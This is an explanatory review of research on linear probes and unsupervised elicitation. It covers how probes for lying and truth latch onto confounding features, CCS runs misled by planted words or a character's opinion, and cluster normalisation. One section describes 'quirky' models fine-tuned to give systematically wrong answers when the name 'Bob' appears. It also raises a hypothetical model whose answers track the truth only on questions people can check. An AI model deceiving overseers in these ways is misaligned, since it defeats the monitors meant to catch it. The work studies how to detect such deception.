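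The researchers tested whether a losing feature does better when it is more intense, since lying might rank low because a single false claim affects only a few tokens and averaging over the passage dilutes it. They rewrote passages to intensify the losing feature, which was possible for 33 of the 37 features. For lying, they made every sentence a dramatic falsehood. The rewrites moved the probe towards the losing feature by only 0.22 nats on average, when clear wins were usually 5 to 20 nats wide, and changed the winner in one of 663 contests. Fine-tuned models moved by 3.7 nats on average, enough to reverse 58% of the near-ties.

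In one test, a classifier was trained on data in which the lies used emotional language and the truthful passages were neutral. It was then given a flat-toned passage in which every sentence was false, including the claim that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. The classifier put this passage in the same class as the neutral, truthful ones, at odds of about 270 to 1.

Fine-tuning gave better results on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, where all the safety-relevant features became stronger, harmfulness most of all. Results for probes remained weaker.

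### Attempts to favour the intended feature

A team that wants the model to use the weaker feature could name that feature in the prompt. The researchers tested this by placing an instruction before the passage, such as to classify it by how many specific figures it contains and ignore everything else. Fine-tuned models moved towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those where they had favoured the competing feature. Models relied less on some of the strongest features when these were named. On the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked even when the named feature was lying.

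The results for the probe averaged over the passage hardly changed, even though the instruction came first and could have affected every later activation. The researchers conclude that naming a feature changes the model's answer without changing how it represents the passage. The data fit this conclusion, but a probe that reads only passage tokens would miss any effect of the instruction at later tokens, where the model prepares its answer.

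Another option is to add conflict examples, labelled according to the intended feature. For both probes and fine-tuned models, the effect depended on the number of these examples, not their fraction of the training set. This would not be true of a probe that behaved exactly like the difference in means, because extra aligned examples would dilute a fixed number of conflict examples. The finding fits better with the theorem by Puli and colleagues, in which the number of conflict examples matters relative to the number of dimensions.

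The researchers also added one kind of conflict example, such as English code, to the training data and tested on the other kind, Spanish prose. This moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats, and the classifier got the other kind right in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the confound was stronger than the intended feature by more than about 12.7 nats. Most of the failures involved safety-relevant behaviours such as lying. When the confound was leetspeak, the extra examples made almost no difference.

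The two-coordinate example from the theory shows how this can happen. Code shifts the activation by 1 and language by 3, and the training set now contains equal numbers of Spanish code at (1, 3), English code at (1, −3) and English prose at (−1, −3), but no Spanish prose. The code passages have mean (1, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 3). With the threshold halfway between the class means, Spanish prose at (−1, 3) scores 11.5 and is misclassified as code. The max-margin direction is (1, 0), which classifies it correctly. In general, the difference in means misclassifies the missing kind of passage when the confound's shift exceeds the concept's by more than about 15%.

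### How far to trust the study

A human designed the experiments and wrote the report for this study, but an automated system built on AI models carried out most of the work. The researchers rate its rigour slightly below that of an interim update from a research training programme. They checked the experimental designs, used an automated reviewer and spot-checked that the code reproduced the main numbers, but did not review the code in detail. They think it is more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and that the overall story has around an 80% chance of being right. They are most concerned about the generation of the passages, which they checked only by reading a sample.

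A short derivation predicts the link between probe strength and mean difference, which gives that result independent support. The ranking of features for probes was also almost the same in four other models from three families, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 on 100 pairs. But agreement between models would not reveal a fault in the passages. If the writing model produced tame lies, for example, lying would look weak in every model.

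The fine-tuning results have no such derivation to support them. They were also less stable, since about 40% of the training runs on near-ties produced a model that gave the same answer to almost every passage.

### Models that answer wrongly on cue

A feature can also track the label because of how the model behaves, even when the text contains nothing unusual. If a team trains a truth probe on questions that the model answers correctly, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, and the probe may detect either one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models whose answers differ from the correct ones when a known signal is present.

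"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" describes 96 "quirky" models, made by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. When the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, the model gives correct answers. When the name is "Bob", it makes a particular mistake. In addition problems, the mistake is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the model bases its answer on whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never". The fine-tuning used LoRA, a technique that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

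The probes were trained on Alice's prompts, with the correct answers as labels, and tested on Bob's prompts, where a probe that had learned to detect the model's answer would reproduce Bob's mistakes. In a harder version, they were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This setup mimics a situation in which people can check only the easy cases.

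Mallen and colleagues report the share of a performance gap that each probe recovers:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a final-layer probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a final-layer probe trained to predict the correct answers in Alice's prompts. On the hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. A probe that recovers 100% of the gap between them is as accurate on Bob's prompts as the ceiling probe is on Alice's.

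| Method | Activations | Alice to Bob, all questions | Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | End of question | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | End of question | 76% | 69% |
| LDA | End of question | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression | Contrast pair | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means | Contrast pair | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | Contrast pair | 66% | 54% |
| First principal component | Contrast pair | 66% | 54% |

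Logistic regression on contrast pairs did best in both tests. The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. On the hard questions, the two supervised methods on contrast pairs differ by 3 percentage points, which is about 0.01 in AUROC.

An early version of the paper used only addition problems and found that difference in means did best, with an AUROC of 81% on Bob's hard questions. That result held for addition but not for questions in general. In the later results, which use activations from the end of the question, difference in means still generalizes better from easy to hard questions than logistic regression on all five arithmetic datasets, for instance by 87% to 74% on addition. Logistic regression wins on the four other datasets with usable figures, for instance by 83% to 65% on whether one sentence implies another. Two more datasets gave meaningless figures because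 the floor and ceiling were almost equal.

### Truth in the middle layers, the model's answer later

The layer matters as well as the training method. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts mostly still detected the correct answer in Bob's. In later layers, results were less predictable, and in the early version of the experiment supervised probes often followed the model's output instead. The labels were identical at every layer, so the difference came from how the network represented the two features that fit them.

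Accuracy on Alice's prompts does not distinguish these cases, so Mallen and colleagues choose the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% of the largest margin at any layer. If the best layer reaches 0.95, they would use the first layer to reach about 0.93. This method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it relies on truth becoming readable before the model's answer does, which may not be so in other models.

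A logistic regression probe trained on Bob's prompts with correct labels recovered 98% of the gap, so the correct answer was available to probes there. Where probes fell short, it was mostly because training on Alice's prompts had not singled out the right direction.

Methods that use no labels can train on questions that nobody can check, but including Bob's prompts in the training data made these methods perform much worse. On Bob's hard questions, CCS fell from 54% to 15% and the first principal component fell from 54% to 36%, even though the researchers used Alice's labels to determine which side of each probe meant "true". This may be because Bob's answers are as consistent under negation as the correct ones.

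A detector of unusual activations may be more useful when nobody knows whether the correlation still holds. One such detector, fitted to the probe scores from all layers on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, even though its fitting data included no examples of Bob. It can't give the correct answer, but it can indicate that the model is working differently than it did on the probe's training data.

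These experiments are less direct evidence for the salience account than the contests between text features. Mallen and colleagues did not compare the variance or mean difference of the correct answer with those of the model's answer, so the change between layers is consistent with the account but does not test it. Fine-tuning also taught each model to distinguish Alice from Bob by name, which may have made the correct answer easier to find in Bob's prompts than it would be in a model that learned to mislead in some other way. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model could instead always rely on a process that matches the truth only on questions people can check. A probe trained on those questions could likewise learn either the truth or the output of that process, and no name in the prompt would mark the cases where they differ.

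### When the two concepts only partly overlap

In the experiments with competing text features, the confound agreed with the label in every training example unless the researchers added counterexamples. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, varied the strength of the correlation instead. They randomly generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present-tense, positive and about science. They then oversampled sentences that were both positive and about science until the two properties had a chosen correlation between 0 and 1.

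The researchers trained logistic regression probes on the middle layers of two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested them on sentences in which the properties were independent. They measured how strongly each probe's score correlated with the property it was supposed to detect. This measure held steady until the correlation between the properties in the training data reached about 0.5, weakened beyond that and dropped sharply from 0.9. The same thing happened when they correlated past tense with passive voice.

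For two evenly split features, a correlation of 0.5 means they agree in 75% of examples, and 0.9 means they agree in 95%. When both methods have plenty of data, logistic regression tolerates a much stronger correlation between the label and a prominent confound than difference in means does, so its drop at high correlations is to be expected.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that, with the best methods, people may not need to worry about a correlated property unless the correlation is nearly complete. Klein's results on surgeons and nurses seem to point the other way, since swapping gendered words moved the scores of probes trained at 90% agreement by up to 42% of the gap between the occupations. The difference may lie mostly in the measure. Suppose a probe's score is c + αl, where c is the concept and l the confound, both ±1 and independent in the test data. Its correlation with the concept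 is

1 / √(1 + α²)

The correlation is still 0.92 with α = 0.42, and it is 0.71 with equal weights on both. A confound can therefore substantially change individual scores while the correlation remains high. Editing single examples shows the mixture much more clearly.

Mueller and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, for a probe that may use only k of them. One picks the k neurons with the largest mean difference between the classes. The other trains a logistic regression probe on all neurons, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, and keeps the neurons with the k largest weights. On Pythia-70M, logistic regression chose better neurons when k was small, but mean differences generally overtook it somewhere between 5 and 10 neurons. A plausible reason is that the mean-difference method scores each neuron separately, so it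 can pick several that carry the same information, which matters most when k is small. These results are only weak evidence about which method finds the better direction in the whole activation.

Mueller and colleagues note that, in principle, a couple of examples in which the concepts differ are enough to separate them. The sharp decline that begins at a correlation of 0.9, where such examples still exist, shows that ordinary probe training doesn't make full use of them.

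### How often real data look like this

Experiments with planted features show what a probe does with a given correlation, but not how common such correlations are in the data used to train probes. Mueller and colleagues say that their own work examines why and when methods fail, and they leave it to larger benchmarks to measure how often. The 37-feature study describes plausible cases. For example, a team collecting sycophantic replies might find them only in conversations where the user is seeking reassurance, and end up with a probe for reassurance-seeking. But the study lists the search for such correlations in existing datasets as future work.

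The study's ranking also depends on which features the researchers chose. Lying lost to most of the features it was paired with, many of which were visible on the surface of the text. In a real dataset, the features that accompany lies might be fainter than leetspeak, or there might be many of them, each only partly correlated with the label. When the researchers tested six features at once instead of two, probes and fine-tuned models agreed less, so strengths measured in pairs may not predict what happens with several confounds.

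The mean difference is the most practical result to apply elsewhere, because a team can measure it for a suspected confound. But measuring it requires passages in which the concept and the confound vary independently, and with enough of them the team could remove the correlation from the training data directly.

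## Experiments in which a planted feature is unrelated to the label

In theory, methods that don't use labels return whichever feature varies most, even if it is independent of the label. To test this, researchers add a feature to each question at random and score the probe against both the correct answers and the planted feature. A probe that detects only the planted feature scores about 50% against the correct answers and 100% against the planted feature.

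### Random words after film reviews

Farquhar and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the failure this way. They tested the language models Chinchilla, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B with further training in following instructions. For each setting they ran CCS, principal components and k-means with 50 random seeds each. They used a probe with random weights as a floor and logistic regression trained on the correct labels as a ceiling. They reported every CCS run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the one with the lowest loss.

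The first experiment used film reviews from IMDb. Each review had two versions that formed a contrast pair, one stating that its sentiment was positive and the other that it was negative. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods identified the sentiment well. The researchers then appended "Banana" to a random half of the questions and "Shed" to the other half, and accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. Principal components and k-means sorted the reviews by the appended word instead. The CCS runs split into groups, and many runs identified the word with 100% accuracy. The runs differed only in their starting weights, so these determined which feature each run found.

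A plot of the first three principal components showed the reviews grouped mainly by word and less clearly by sentiment. This supports the salience account, if salience means variance, because the activations still encoded sentiment but varied less with it than with the word.

The outcome depended on the feature competing with the appended word. On DBpedia, a dataset about the topics of short texts, the correct answer lay along Chinchilla's first principal component and the appended word along the second. Principal components and k-means stayed accurate, while CCS sometimes found the correct answer and sometimes the appended word. The random words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models, though some of its CCS runs still detected them.

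Farquhar and colleagues measured the accuracy of logistic regression on its own training data. A probe with thousands of dimensions can memorise its examples, so the ceiling in these experiments is weaker than it looks. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on the language model Mistral-7B with a held-out test set in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. With the random words present, logistic regression reached 94% on sentiment, while CCS reached 53% and principal components 51%. The sentiment was therefore easy to read, but the unsupervised methods failed to find it.

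### A character's opinion

Few real datasets contain anything like "Banana" and "Shed", so Farquhar and colleagues next planted a more natural feature, the opinion of a character called Alice. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. It then gave the review, followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and ended with the question "What do you think?" and one of the two answers.

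On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment at every layer the researchers tried. This time CCS did so consistently. A single mention of her opinion produced this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL required several repetitions.

What these probes detected is less certain. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by checking whether the two sentiment words in the prompt ("positive" or "negative") match. The prompt also makes agreeing with Alice a natural continuation, so a probe that detected the model's own next answer might do the same. The probe misses the review's sentiment under each of these explanations, so the method fails, but the experiment does not show that the model represents Alice's beliefs.

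In the third experiment, Alice's opinion appeared only in the prompt's three worked examples. The task was to choose a text's topic from two options. In the modified version, Alice gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, explaining that she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would give, though they did well on the other topics. Principal components and k-means mostly stayed accurate.

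Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, no CCS probe came close to zero accuracy on the company texts, and the first principal component separated correct from incorrect answers almost perfectly. They think model size is the most likely reason, since Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and Mistral-7B about a tenth as many. But Alice's habit did lower the accuracy of Mistral-7B's own answers on company texts, from 96% to 39%. A feature can therefore change a model's answers without being the feature that explains the most variance in its contrast pairs.

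### The wording of the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues also ran a test with no planted feature, changing only the wording of the prompt. They used three prompts with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. The "literal" prompt added an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt presented the same text as an instruction given to a Professor Smith, and the answer as the professor's response.

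On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did poorly with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially principal components and k-means. Laurito and colleagues judged many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, so they based their main test on CommonClaim, another dataset of true and false statements. The table gives average accuracies for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
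|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| First principal component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

Logistic regression scored the same under all three prompts, so the correct answer was equally easy to read each time, but the unsupervised methods varied in how well they picked it out. A researcher without labels cannot tell which prompt works best, and could just as well have written the default one.

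Farquhar and colleagues found high agreement between CCS and principal components, but this is weak evidence that the two methods find the same direction. Two methods that are each 80% accurate and make independent errors would agree on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²), and accurate methods tend to fail on the same hard questions, which raises their agreement further. The experiments with planted features are better evidence, because both methods often followed a planted feature that matched the correct answer only half the time.

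### Why a word in both halves does not cancel

The same word follows both halves of a contrast pair, so "Banana" and "Shed" can mislead a probe only if the network also combines them with the answer. Laurito and colleagues use the exclusive or (XOR) as an example of such a combination. The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is present. Let rᵢ be +1 if question i ends in "Banana" and −1 if it ends in "Shed". Suppose the network has a direction u_mix for whether "positive" occurs with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", as opposed to the other two combinations. This feature has opposite values in the two halves of a pair, so the pair difference becomes

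Δᵢ = tᵢ u_truth + k rᵢ u_mix

where k is the strength of the combined feature relative to truth. Half of the questions have each word, so the last term averages to zero and ordinary normalisation leaves it in place. If k is above 1 and the two directions are at right angles, the first principal component is u_mix, and a probe along it sorts questions by their last word.

The position of the planted words probably helped, because Farquhar and colleagues took each activation from the last token of the text, which in this experiment belonged to the planted word. The network had just processed the answer when it reached "Banana" or "Shed", so that activation is likely to contain a combination of the two.

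### Cluster normalisation

This account suggests a remedy. If researchers could separate the "Banana" questions from the "Shed" questions without being told which is which, they could normalise each group on its own. Laurito and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair. Truth and the answer word have opposite signs in the two halves, so they drop out, while the features that the halves share remain.
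2. Group the averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "positive" activations from every "positive" activation, do the same for the "negative" ones, and rescale both.
4. Train CCS, or compute the first principal component, on the normalised activations.

In a cluster that contains only "Banana" questions, rᵢ is always +1, so the term k u_mix is the same for every pair and subtracting the mean removes it. The truth term varies from question to question, so it remains.

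Laurito and colleagues trained on the cluster-normalised activations but applied ordinary normalisation to the test data, so the distractor was still present when they measured accuracy. The table shows their results on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

| Method | Random words, ordinary | Random words, by cluster | Alice's opinion, ordinary | Alice's opinion, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
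| First principal component | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| Logistic regression (ceiling) | 94% | | 85% | |

Cluster normalisation closed more than half of the gap between CCS and the ceiling in both experiments, but it hardly helped principal components when the planted feature was Alice's opinion. It also helped on average across six models, though not for Phi-2 in the opinion experiment. It made no real difference to the prompt-wording results, where there was no planted feature to remove.

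The method does not remove features that combine the distractor with truth. Such a feature would change sign between the "Banana" and "Shed" clusters, so a probe that followed it would be right on one group and wrong on the other. The method also assumes that the pair averages carry no information about the correct answer. If a cluster contained only positive reviews, the truth term would be constant within it, and normalisation would remove the feature the researchers wanted. This could happen with film reviews, because both halves of a pair contain the whole review. Laurito and colleagues say that the assumption seems to hold in practice but may need further study.

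### A wider range of methods

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran similar tests with more methods, on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. One set of tests used GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to judge the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. The researchers then planted one of three features, at random with respect to correctness:

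- Sycophancy: the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the answer found in one of the solutions.
- Punctuation: one solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- Tense: one solution was in the past or future tense.

Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the planted feature was the professor's answer, less than 5 when it was the punctuation and less than 2 when it was the tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer is the most salient of the three to the model. They inferred this from the drop in accuracy and did not measure variance or mean difference separately, so the result alone cannot confirm the salience account.

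The theory of contrast pairs offers another reason for the order. The professor's answer supports either "True" or "False", so agreement with the professor has opposite values in the two halves of a pair. A solution's punctuation and tense are the same in both halves, so they can affect the pair difference only if the network combines them with the answer, as in the XOR account. The three features may therefore differ in how directly they affect the pair difference, as well as in how prominent they are in the text.

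Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalisation against the professor's answer, with both CCS and principal components, and found no appreciable gain over ordinary normalisation. They did not investigate why. In the earlier experiments, the planted words "Banana" and "Shed", or Alice's "positive" and "negative", were the same across hundreds of questions. The professor gives a different number each time, which must be compared with both solutions to see which one it supports. The pair averages may therefore not form two groups that correspond to the professor's choice.

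### Two real features in competition

The second kind of test used unedited political statements from the LIAR dataset, which are labeled for factual accuracy. The researchers also had an uncorrelated label for political leaning. One prompt described the statement as left-wing, and another described it as factually correct.

With the prompt about politics, every method's predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy, as they should. With the prompt about facts, this was still true of every method that used no labels from the task, except the ensembles of principal components described below. A model of this size may not know whether many of the statements are true. That could explain poor accuracy on facts, but not why the predictions followed political leaning, which the prompt had not asked about.

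The result was similar on Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from news sites. When the task was to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit, almost every method's labels matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, which uses no probe and instead repeatedly prompts the model with examples labelled with its own earlier predictions. On LIAR, however, bootstrapped prompting's labels followed political leaning, as the other methods' labels did.

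These tests come closer to real use than random words do, because both features occur naturally and a team could reasonably want either one.

### Easy labels, ensembles and hybrids

People who cannot label hard questions can often label easy ones, so Canavan and colleagues also trained probes on Marks and Tegmark's dataset of labelled statements that one number is larger than another. They compared these "easy-to-hard" probes with a ceiling, a supervised probe trained on the correct labels for the task itself. Although the easy-to-hard probes were trained on correct truth labels, they too followed political leaning on LIAR when the question was about facts.

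The theory of trained probes suggests that this happens because political leaning does not vary in statements about numbers, so training does not push the probe away from the political direction. Even a small overlap with that direction can then dominate the score on statements that differ strongly in politics.

One proposed remedy adds the CCS loss on the unlabelled target questions to the supervised loss on the easy ones. The CCS loss is meant to find salient concepts, and the labels are meant to rule out the wrong ones. But if the easy statements don't vary in political leaning, the weight the probe puts on it doesn't change the supervised loss. Only the CCS loss then affects that weight, and a political probe can reach as low a CCS loss as a factual one.

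The other remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of either 128 or 256 probes. The probes are random directions or the leading principal components, and there are two ways to weight them:

- Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the training examples.
- Easy-to-hard weighting gives more weight to probes that do well on the labelled number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on these gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance.

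When the probes are random, consensus weighting tends to pull the ensemble towards the direction with the largest variance, which is the one that misleads the simpler methods. Suppose the pair differences are roughly Gaussian with covariance Σ, and the ensemble currently points along v. The rule then reverses exactly those probes whose dot product with Σv is negative, so each added probe moves the ensemble towards Σv on average. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by Σ is a standard way to compute the first principal component, which is the direction with the largest variance.

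Ensembles of principal components can do better because the wanted feature may lie along a later component that the first would otherwise obscure. That fits their success on LIAR. But when Canavan and colleagues rescaled the probes to equal variance, so that no high-variance direction could dominate, the ensembles did worse on the maths problems with the professor's answer. Overall, the researchers found that ensembles and hybrids sometimes outperformed the other methods but were not reliable against salient distractors.

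Two of their choices make the unsupervised methods look better than they would in practice. They picked the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified maths problems, and used the correct labels to decide which side of each unsupervised probe meant "true". Without labels, nobody could make either choice that way.

### When the wanted concept is not salient

Unsupervised methods can also fail without a distractor, if the model has no reason to pick out the wanted concept. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, showed this with internal coherence maximisation (ICM), a method that works on a model's predictions and trains no probe. ICM searches for a set of labels D with a high score

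U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labels) − (number of logical inconsistencies)

The first term of the score is high if the model can predict each label from the others. The second penalises contradictions, such as calling poem A better than poem B and B better than A. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it.

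On standard tasks, training on ICM's labels gave 77% accuracy on maths solutions and 91% on TruthfulQA, compared with 67% and 63% for CCS. These results were within about a point of training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues see ICM as an answer to the problem Farquhar and colleagues raised, but their benchmarks contained no planted distractor. Earlier work found bootstrapped prompting about as accurate as ICM with much less compute, but on LIAR it followed political leaning.

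One test of ICM's limits used an invented person who loves poems about the sun. Each generated pair had one poem with the word "sun" and one without, and the poem with it was labelled as better. The prompt asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing.

The model could surely have detected the word "sun", which is as easy to spot as "Banana". But nothing in the question connected the word to quality, and other ideas of what makes a good poem could also produce labels that predict each other. Wen and colleagues say that the concept was not "salient", which here refers to whether it matched the model's understanding of the question, not to variance.

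### Can an unsupervised method be told which feature is wanted?

Suppose one team wants a probe for the sentiment of the film reviews and another wants a probe for Alice's opinion. If both use the same prompts and the same unsupervised method, they get the same probe, apart from random variation between runs, so it can be right for at most one of them. A better loss would not change this, because the activations are the same for both teams. Farquhar and colleagues compare the problem to an earlier finding that machine-learning methods seemingly cannot separate a dataset's underlying factors without supervision.

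The teams therefore have to supply the missing information. They could put it in the prompt, but the LIAR results show that methods may follow the same feature whichever question the prompt contains. The instruction can have more effect on methods that use the model's answers, as it did with bootstrapped prompting on Civil Comments and with fine-tuned models in the contests between correlated features. Even then, Wen and colleagues think people should check whether the model interprets the instruction as intended.

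Labels on easy questions also provide information, but using them makes the method partly supervised and rules out only the features that vary among those questions. Labels on the hard questions would remove the remaining ambiguity, but Farquhar and colleagues note that people may not be able to provide them for systems that know more than they do. They consider it unclear whether supervised or unsupervised methods face the harder problem. In *Discussion* (2023), a post about their paper, they said they were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for aligning AI systems, and about 70% confident of the same for unsupervised consistency-based methods in general.

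A team that uses an unsupervised probe on questions nobody can answer can't measure the probe's accuracy. It can still plant a feature at random, as these experiments did, and check whether the probe's answers follow it, because the team knows where it planted the feature. A probe that fails this test is unsafe to rely on, but passing shows only that the probe resists the kinds of feature the team thought to plant.

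## Probes trained on ordinary data: shortcuts found afterwards, and rival explanations

Researchers who plant a feature in a dataset know what a misled probe has learned. With an ordinary dataset, they usually notice only that a probe does worse on new data, which can have causes other than a confound. To show that a particular confound is responsible, they have to identify it and find or build examples in which either the confound or the concept is present without the other. Klein did this for gender by editing the biographies of surgeons and nurses. Other studies of ordinary data infer the confound from a fall in accuracy.

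### Text probability and truth

A language model learns to predict likely text, so its activations probably encode how likely a statement is, and true statements are often more likely than false ones. Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation between text probability and truth of 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about what a Spanish word means. With "not" added, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false.

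These correlations are strong enough for text probability to be mistaken for truth. If the log probabilities are roughly normal within each class, a threshold halfway between the class averages would correctly classify 95% of the city statements and almost all of the translations. The same rule would correctly classify only 21% of the negated city statements and 3% of the negated translations.

Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell whether a passage ended with the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, using 10,000 passages sampled from LLaMA-13B. The passages were not factual statements, so the labels did not depend on truth. The probes classified the translation statements accurately, but did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth are anticorrelated. A truth probe trained on translations could therefore be detecting likely text, and testing it on more translations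 would not reveal this.

The evidence that real truth probes did this is less direct. Adding negated city statements to the training set helped mainly on negated translations. A probe that mixed truth with text probability would improve in this way, but so might any probe whose original training data lacked the word "not".

A second comparison avoids this problem. Adding statements such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four" to a training set of "larger than" statements also raised average accuracy on the other datasets, which have very different wording. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some feature other than truth agrees with the label for "larger than" and disagrees with it for "smaller than", so training on both cancels the correlation. They did not identify this feature, but for cities they propose "close association", such as that between Beijing and China, which overlaps with text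 probability but is not identical to it.

Text probability is therefore a named confound with a demonstrated effect on probes trained to detect it, but these experiments did not measure how much of a truth probe's score came from it. One way to measure this would be to compare the probe's scores on true statements about famous and obscure cities, which differ in probability but not in truth. On the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the translations correctly, but this does not settle the matter, because text probability alone would do about as well on that test.

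Marks and Tegmark also point out that their statements are all simple and uncontroversial, so a probe for what people commonly believe would give the same answers on them as a probe for truth.

### A vector trained on a probe's mistakes

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, looked for shortcuts without naming them in advance. They probed ResNet50, an image-recognition network, for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For horses, the procedure was:

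1. Train a logistic regression probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run the probe on more images without horses until it has wrongly classified 50 of them as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from the original 50 images without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same held-out images, half of which contain horses.

The second probe's training data contains no horses. Averaged over all the concepts, such probes were 74% accurate, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing. The weight vectors of the two probes for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The similarity between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same scenes, was 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

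The accuracy figures show that a probe can reach 74% when trained without any examples of its concept. The similarity between the vectors is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because step 2 selects images by the first probe's score. Suppose a probe for code uses only the code direction, along which code averages +1 and prose −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. This probe is 84% accurate. The prose it misclassifies has an average value of about +0.5, so a second probe trained on those mistakes would learn the same direction and reach about 83%. Noise in the code signal would be enough to make the two probes agree almost perfectly, without either relying on a confound.

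In another test, they did target a named feature, the background, by replacing it in each test image with a random image that did not contain the concept.

| Probe | Ordinary test images | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83% | 55% |
| Difference in means | 80% | 54% |
| Trained on object outlines | 63% | 59% |

The probes in the last row learned to give high scores only at the positions the object covers. They were less accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy fell little when the background changed. Visualisations also suggest that the logistic regression probes relied on the background. The one for cars responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for buildings often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps detecting sky.

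This is good evidence that the ordinary probes relied on backgrounds, though perhaps less than the size of the drop suggests. Some objects cover as little as 1% of an image, so a random background changes most of the activation and may confuse even a probe that had not learned any particular background. Moving horses from fields to living rooms, and putting other animals in the fields, would separate this confusion from reliance on backgrounds.

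Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also varied the number of training images per class from 10 to 250. Logistic regression improved steadily, while difference in means did well with few images and then stopped improving. As they point out, one counterexample among 100 images barely changes an average but can shift a decision boundary.

### Probes that do worse on a new source

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict how well a language learner writes on the standard European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages and took activations from seven models that convert a text into a single vector. Their main measure is an agreement score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance, and penalises large errors more than small ones.

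The probes scored 0.587 on average when the test essays came from the same nine collections as the training essays. When the researchers trained on eight collections and tested on the remaining one, the average fell to 0.379. They attribute the fall to properties of each collection, such as its topics, language, type of task and method of rating.

Some of these properties carry information about the label. The Italian collection has almost no essays above level B1, and one of the English collections has almost none below it, so a probe that recognised the collection could narrow down the level. But with the levels numbered from 1 to 5, and C1 and C2 combined as in the study, an essay's collection accounts for only about 17% of the variance in level. Topic might be more informative if beginners and advanced learners in the same collection wrote on different subjects, but the study doesn't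 measure that.

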